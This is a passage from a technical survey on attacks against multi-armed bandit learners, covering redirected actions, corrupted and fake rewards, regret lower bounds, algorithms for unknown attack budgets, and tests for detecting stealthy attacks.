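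*Action-robust* reinforcement learning makes this kind of value the explicit goal. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) and *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) look for the policy that performs best when its actions may be altered. Suppose that with probability ρ, an adversary replaces the chosen action with the worst one available. If q(a) is the value of actually executing action a, the value of choosing it is

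(1 − ρ) · q(a) + ρ · min_b q(b)

In a bandit problem, the second term is the same for every choice, so the best arm stays the best. With several steps, the ranking can change because an altered action does more damage in some states than in others.

Suppose a robot can take a short route past a staircase or a longer route that avoids it. Without interference, the short route is worth 10 and the long one 7. On either route, there is a 10% chance that the adversary alters one of the robot's movements. If this happens on the short route, the robot falls down the stairs and the route's value drops to −50. On the long route, the value drops to 6. The short route is therefore worth 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 50 = 4 on average and the long one 6.9, so the robust policy takes the long route. If nobody interferes, this policy earns 3 less per trip than the short route would. The designer has to choose ρ in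 advance, much as MOUCB's user has to choose A.

The mixture mean is the right quantity if the learner is judged by the rewards it receives and future interference matches past interference. Otherwise it can be misleading. Suppose the adversary in the headline example can make only 4,900 more swaps. If the site keeps choosing A, it loses at most 4,900 · 0.08 = 392 clicks compared with B during the attack. Afterwards it gains 0.10 clicks per visitor and recovers the loss after about 3,900 visitors. A site that relied on A's mixture mean would stay with B and miss this gain.

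Compliance can change in the same way when a trial ends. Kallus points out that once there is enough evidence that a treatment works, all patients might take what they are assigned. In his example, treatment 3 is the best to assign during the trial, with a value of 0. If everyone complied afterwards, its value would fall to −0.75, and treatment 2, the worst assignment during the trial, would become the best.

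## 2021 to 2026: unknown budgets, lower limits and detection

MOUCB needs an upper limit A on the number of redirected rounds, but the learner isn't given A, and a wrong value can hurt its performance. Wang and colleagues study this problem for altered rewards. Their adversary sees the chosen arm and its reward before changing the reward, and the budget C is the total size of the changes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

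Their regret guarantees also cover redirection. With rewards between 0 and 1, each redirected round uses at most one unit of budget, so each regret bound below holds with A in place of C. (Counting regret by executed arms adds at most A · D, where D is again the gap between the highest and lowest true means.) For unbounded rewards, the learner must count changes in means, A · D, instead of redirected rounds.

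For a known budget, Wang and colleagues use the elimination learner with the C/N term, which they call SE-WR. Its regret is of order Σ log T / Δ_i + KC, so the bound becomes useless when some gaps are tiny. They therefore add a stopping rule. Once the remaining arms differ by no more than about some ε, the learner stops comparing them and takes them in turn until the end. Up to constants, the regret is then at most

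K log(KT/δ)/ε + KC + εT

The first two terms come from the comparison, and the last from the rounds after it. With ε = √(K log(KT/δ)/T), the total is of order √(KT log(KT/δ)) + KC. A second version of the rule stops after T/K choices per arm and has regret of order √(KT(log(KT/δ) + C)). This guarantee is weaker when KC is below T, but it will be useful for unknown budgets because C is under the square root.

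### Why every learner loses on the order of A

Even a cleverer learner cannot avoid the loss that grows with the budget. Suppose a site has two headlines with click rates of 0.20 and 0.10 but doesn't know which is better. Whenever the site chooses the better headline, the adversary shows the weaker one instead. Until the budget runs out, every visitor clicks with probability 0.10 whichever headline the site chooses, so the site can't learn from the clicks which one is better.

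The adversary has enough redirections for the first A rounds. During those rounds the learner receives the same data in both worlds, so its average behavior is the same in both. On average, it chooses at least one of the two headlines in A/2 or more of these rounds. In the world where that headline is the weaker one, the expected regret is at least A · D/2, even if the learner is given A. If we count executed arms instead, the regret is A · D in both worlds, because visitors see only the weaker headline.

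The regret also grows with the number of arms, K, because the adversary uses its budget only when the learner chooses the best arm. Wang and colleagues prove that some attack causes a regret of at least a constant times KC if T exceeds KC. They credit the result to Bogunovic and co-authors, who derived it for linear bandits in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020).

The proof works for redirection with small changes. Let K be even, and let one arm be better than all the others by D. The adversary redirects every choice of it, so all arms look equally good. After KA/2 rounds, at least half the arms have had no more than A choices each. If the best arm is among them, the learner has no evidence for it yet and has spent all but A of these rounds on poor arms. The regret is at least

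(K/2 − 1) · A · D

(If the learner randomises, this still happens for some arm with probability at least 1/2.) With ten arms and A = 3,000, this loss is 12,000 · D. On the same problem, MOUCB loses 54,000 · D in its opening alone. A better learner might reduce the loss by a constant factor, but no learner can avoid a worst-case loss of order K · A · D.

When the adversary must commit before the learner draws its arm, BARBAR's bound contains the term KC. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removes the factor K with a variant called BARBAT. Under redirection the factor is unavoidable, because the adversary sees the learner's choice first.

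### What it costs not to know the budget

A learner that doesn't know the budget should ideally lose little when nobody attacks and only gradually more as the attack grows. The following two worlds show why it can't have both:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet world | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | none |
| Attacked world | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | every choice of arm 1 to arm 3 |

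The data look the same in both worlds until the adversary runs out of redirections. In the quiet world, each choice of arm 1 loses 0.08, so a learner whose expected regret there is R chooses arm 1 at most R/0.08 times on average. With probability at least 1/2, an adversary that can make 2R/0.08 redirections will therefore still have some left at the end of the run. In that case, the learner loses at least 0.10 in every round of the attacked world.

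Wang and colleagues adapt a general result for altered rewards from earlier papers. If a learner has regret R without an attack, some attack with a budget of order R makes its regret proportional to T. A budget of order log T is therefore enough to defeat a learner whose regret without an attack is of order log T, and a budget of order √T is enough if that regret is of order √T.

This limits the possible regret bounds. If a learner guarantees regret of order √T + C^β for every C, then β must be at least 2, because the regret can be of order T when C = √T. In a bound of the form √T · C^β, β must be at least 1. More generally, if T^α replaces √T, with α between 1/2 and 1, the smallest possible exponents are 1/α and 1/α − 1, respectively. A learner that accepts more regret when there is little or no attack could therefore make its regret grow more slowly with C. No learner can match BARBAR's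 combination of a logarithmic term and a term proportional to C against an adversary who sees the learner's choice.

### Three ways to handle an unknown budget

The simplest method is to run SE-WR with √(T/K) as the guessed budget, which is 316 for a million rounds and ten arms. The regret is of order √(KT), ignoring logarithms, if the true budget is no larger than the guess, and there is no useful guarantee if it is larger.

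Wang and colleagues also propose PE-WR, which works in phases of doubling length. In each phase, it decides which arms to drop using only that phase's records, and it assumes a separate budget for each phase. In the example, the assumed budget is 316 for each of the first ten phases and 256 for the eleventh, then halves each phase to reach 4 in the seventeenth and last.

The later phases allow for less corruption because a mistake in a long phase tends to be small. If the true budget exceeds the allowance, the learner may drop the best arm, but only if another arm has a similar average. In a phase of L rounds, the surviving arm is worse than the dropped one by at most about 2CK/L per round, or 2CK over the whole phase. This loss doubles with every later phase. But the allowance is below C only in about the last log₂ C phases, so the doubling multiplies the loss by at most about C. The regret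 is of order √(KT) + KC², again without logarithms.

This bound is no better than the one for the simple guess. KC² exceeds √(KT) once C is above (T/K)^(1/4), about 18 here, whereas the guess keeps the regret near √(KT) up to C = 316. In practice, PE-WR has the advantage that its smaller allowances let it drop poor arms sooner when nobody attacks.

MS-SE-WR, the third method, runs about log₂ T copies of SE-WR with the second stopping rule. The copies assume budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a master algorithm learns from the rewards which copy to follow. One master, CORRAL, squares the factor in front of √T in the best copy's bound, so √(KC) becomes KC. With the first stopping rule, the factor C√K would have become KC². Another master, EXP3.P, leaves the factor unchanged but replaces √T with T^(2/3).

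The table shows how large the budget can be before each bound reaches T and becomes useless. It assumes a million rounds and ten arms, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Learner | Regret bound | Largest useful budget |
|---|---|---|
| SE-WR with stopping rule, C known | √(KT) + KC | about 100,000 |
| SE-WR with a guess of √(T/K) | √(KT) up to the guess | 316 |
| PE-WR | √(KT) + KC² | 316 |
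| MS-SE-WR with CORRAL | KC√T | 100 |
| MS-SE-WR with EXP3.P | √(KC) · T^(2/3) | 1,000 |

Not knowing the budget thus makes the largest attack that a learner can provably survive at least a hundred times smaller. The results in the last two rows also seem less certain than the others, because their proof takes the master's guarantee from work on stochastic bandits and doesn't separately bound how altered rewards affect the master's choice among the copies. The master chooses at random, and this adversary acts after that choice.

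For clicks, the budgets in the table can be read as numbers of redirected rounds. PE-WR can do better if the arms' means are close together, because its analysis uses the budget only to limit the error of an average, and the martingale bound allows A · D in place of C there. The learner doesn't need to know D. With D = 0.1, no learner can lose more than 100,000 clicks in a million rounds, and PE-WR's bound stays below that for up to about 1,000 redirected rounds.

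### The experiments

Wang and colleagues tested these learners on ten arms with click rates from 0.45 to 0.90, over 200,000 rounds and with budgets of 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000. The adversary used Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB until its budget ran out. Without an attack, PE-WR did better than the simple guess. The layered learner from 2018 performed poorly with a budget of 6,000 and failed with 9,000. Among the learners that didn't know the budget, only MS-SE-WR still had regret that grew more slowly than T at 9,000.

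Over 200,000 rounds, PE-WR's bound is useless for budgets above about 141, and MS-SE-WR's better bound is useless above about 342. All three attacks had budgets far above these limits, so the results provide little evidence about the guarantees. The learners withstood one type of attack, which was designed for UCB.

Wang and colleagues report that, for known budgets, SE-WR's regret grew more slowly than T at all budgets, which is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm. SE-WR drops an arm only if its average trails the highest by more than two confidence radii, each including the C/N term. If it takes all ten arms in turn, each has 20,000 records at the end, and the required difference is still about 0.66 with C = 6,000 and δ = 0.05. The largest true gap is 0.45, and an attack spread over nine arms can't widen it enough. SE-WR should therefore never drop an arm, and its regret should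 be about 45,000, the same as for random choice. The code may have used a narrower radius than the paper.

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to use poisoned records to pick good arms, while training attackers against it. The transformer outperformed standard robust algorithms against a learned attacker, but it has no regret guarantee, and the attackers alter only rewards.

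### Looking for a change in an arm's record

The learner could also try to detect an attack instead of allowing for one at all times. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes a test of homogeneity, which checks whether all of an arm's rewards could have come from the same distribution. The learner keeps every past average of the arm's rewards, each with its own confidence radius β, and raises an alarm if no single value lies within all the resulting intervals. Without an attack, all the intervals contain the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ, so the chance of a false alarm during the whole run is at most δ.

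The test protects UCB if the arm chosen in round 1 starts with a high recorded reward. Suppose this reward exceeds the target's true mean by more than β(1), and write h for the excess over β(1). If the attack never sets off the alarm, then with probability at least 1 − 1/T³ UCB chooses the target at most

max{ 3C/h, 81σ² log T / h², (π²K/(3δ))^(2/5) }

times. If C grows more slowly than T, the target gets only a vanishing share of the rounds. The first record limits how far the arm's average can later fall without triggering the alarm, and that is not far enough to put it behind the target. There is a similar result for ε-greedy.

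If the first reward is lower than that, an attack can succeed without being noticed. Wang, Wang and Wang construct an attack that subtracts a fixed amount, chosen separately for each remaining non-target arm, from all of that arm's rewards, including the first. The differences between the arm's successive averages stay the same, so the alarm goes off no more often than without an attack. Only the arm from round 1 needs special treatment, because the attacker doesn't yet know how much to subtract. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms and normally distributed rewards, the test usually detected the attack by Jun and colleagues but never detected the new one.

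An adversary who redirects a constant share of an arm's choices from the first round might escape the test in the same way, and with clicks it does. If the adversary redirects each choice independently, with the same probability and always to the same substitute, the arm's record looks like that of an honest arm with a different click rate, as in the earlier three-headline example, so no other test on that record can do better.

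For other rewards, whether the alarm goes off depends on the noise. Suppose an arm has mean 0.9, its substitute has mean 0.1, the noise scale is 0.1, and the adversary redirects half the choices. With ten arms and δ = 0.05, β(1) is 0.36. If the first reward is 0.9, its interval begins at 0.54, but the average later approaches 0.5. Ignoring chance variation, the alarm goes off after about 215 records, even though the share is constant, because the rewards vary more than the noise scale allows. The adversary can avoid the alarm by redirecting every choice, since all the records then come from the substitute.

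Liu and Lai's attack on UCB does neither, because it does not alter the first K rounds. In their basic simulation, the best arm's first reward is about 1.0 and nearly all later ones are about 0.1. The test would typically detect this by the fourth record. With clicks, β(1) is about 1.8, so a single genuine record provides no information.

More genuine records make a later attack easier to detect. Suppose a site with three headlines has shown one of them 1,000 times, with a click rate of 0.20. An adversary then starts replacing that headline every time with one that has a rate of 0.02. Ignoring chance variation, the alarm goes off after about 4,100 redirections. An adversary with a limited budget also changes the recorded click rate when it stops, but that change can reveal the attack only after it has ended.

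Wang, Wang and Wang leave open what the learner should do after an alarm, but suggest restarting the estimates as one possible response. Restarting discards the false records, but it also lets the adversary redirect a constant share of actions from a new first round.

### Fake records and the cost of promoting the worst arm

Recent studies of attacks with bounded rewards change two earlier conclusions. One was that an adversary must keep interfering with UCB, because UCB keeps returning to the arm it underestimates. Zeng and colleagues consider an attacker who adds fake records, such as invented reviews, without changing genuine ones. Fake records lower an arm's average and raise its count, which shrinks its bonus. Once the arm's average is far enough below the target's, UCB doesn't return to it before round exp(N_i · δ_0²), where δ_0 is a margin that the attacker chooses. With log T / δ_0²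 records, that round comes after the run ends, so the attacker can add one batch per arm and stop.

The attack requires the lowest valid reward to be well below the target's average. Learners with a C/N term can still protect themselves, because if F of an arm's N records are fake and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fake records shift the average by at most F/N. But the learner can't use D in this term, because fake rewards may lie outside the range of the arms' means.

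The second conclusion concerns attacks that target the worst arm. Liu and Lai's two-sided attack redirected on the order of T^(2/3) (log T)^(1/3) rounds, but it wasn't clear whether a better attack could succeed with fewer. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) find the same rate for an attacker who adds fake records to the log from which UCB starts. They also prove that no such attack can achieve a lower rate when it must make UCB choose the target in every round and the target's mean is very close to the lowest possible reward.

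They suppose that, in the last round, the target's average plus bonus is ρ above the lowest possible reward. The target has nearly T records by then, so raising its average by ρ takes about ρT/R favorable ones, where R is the range of rewards. Every other arm's bonus must be at most ρ, which takes 9σ² log T / ρ² records per arm. The total number of fake records is smallest when two-thirds of them go to the target.

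The same reasoning applies to redirection, with D in place of R. The records of the other arms are now the learner's own choices, and the adversary has to redirect nearly all choices of arms that are clearly better than the worst. The adversary therefore can't improve on Liu and Lai's rate in T if it is to make UCB choose the worst arm in almost every round.

The overview of robust bandit algorithms in Zeng, Poon and colleagues covers defences against corrupted rewards but names none designed for redirected actions.
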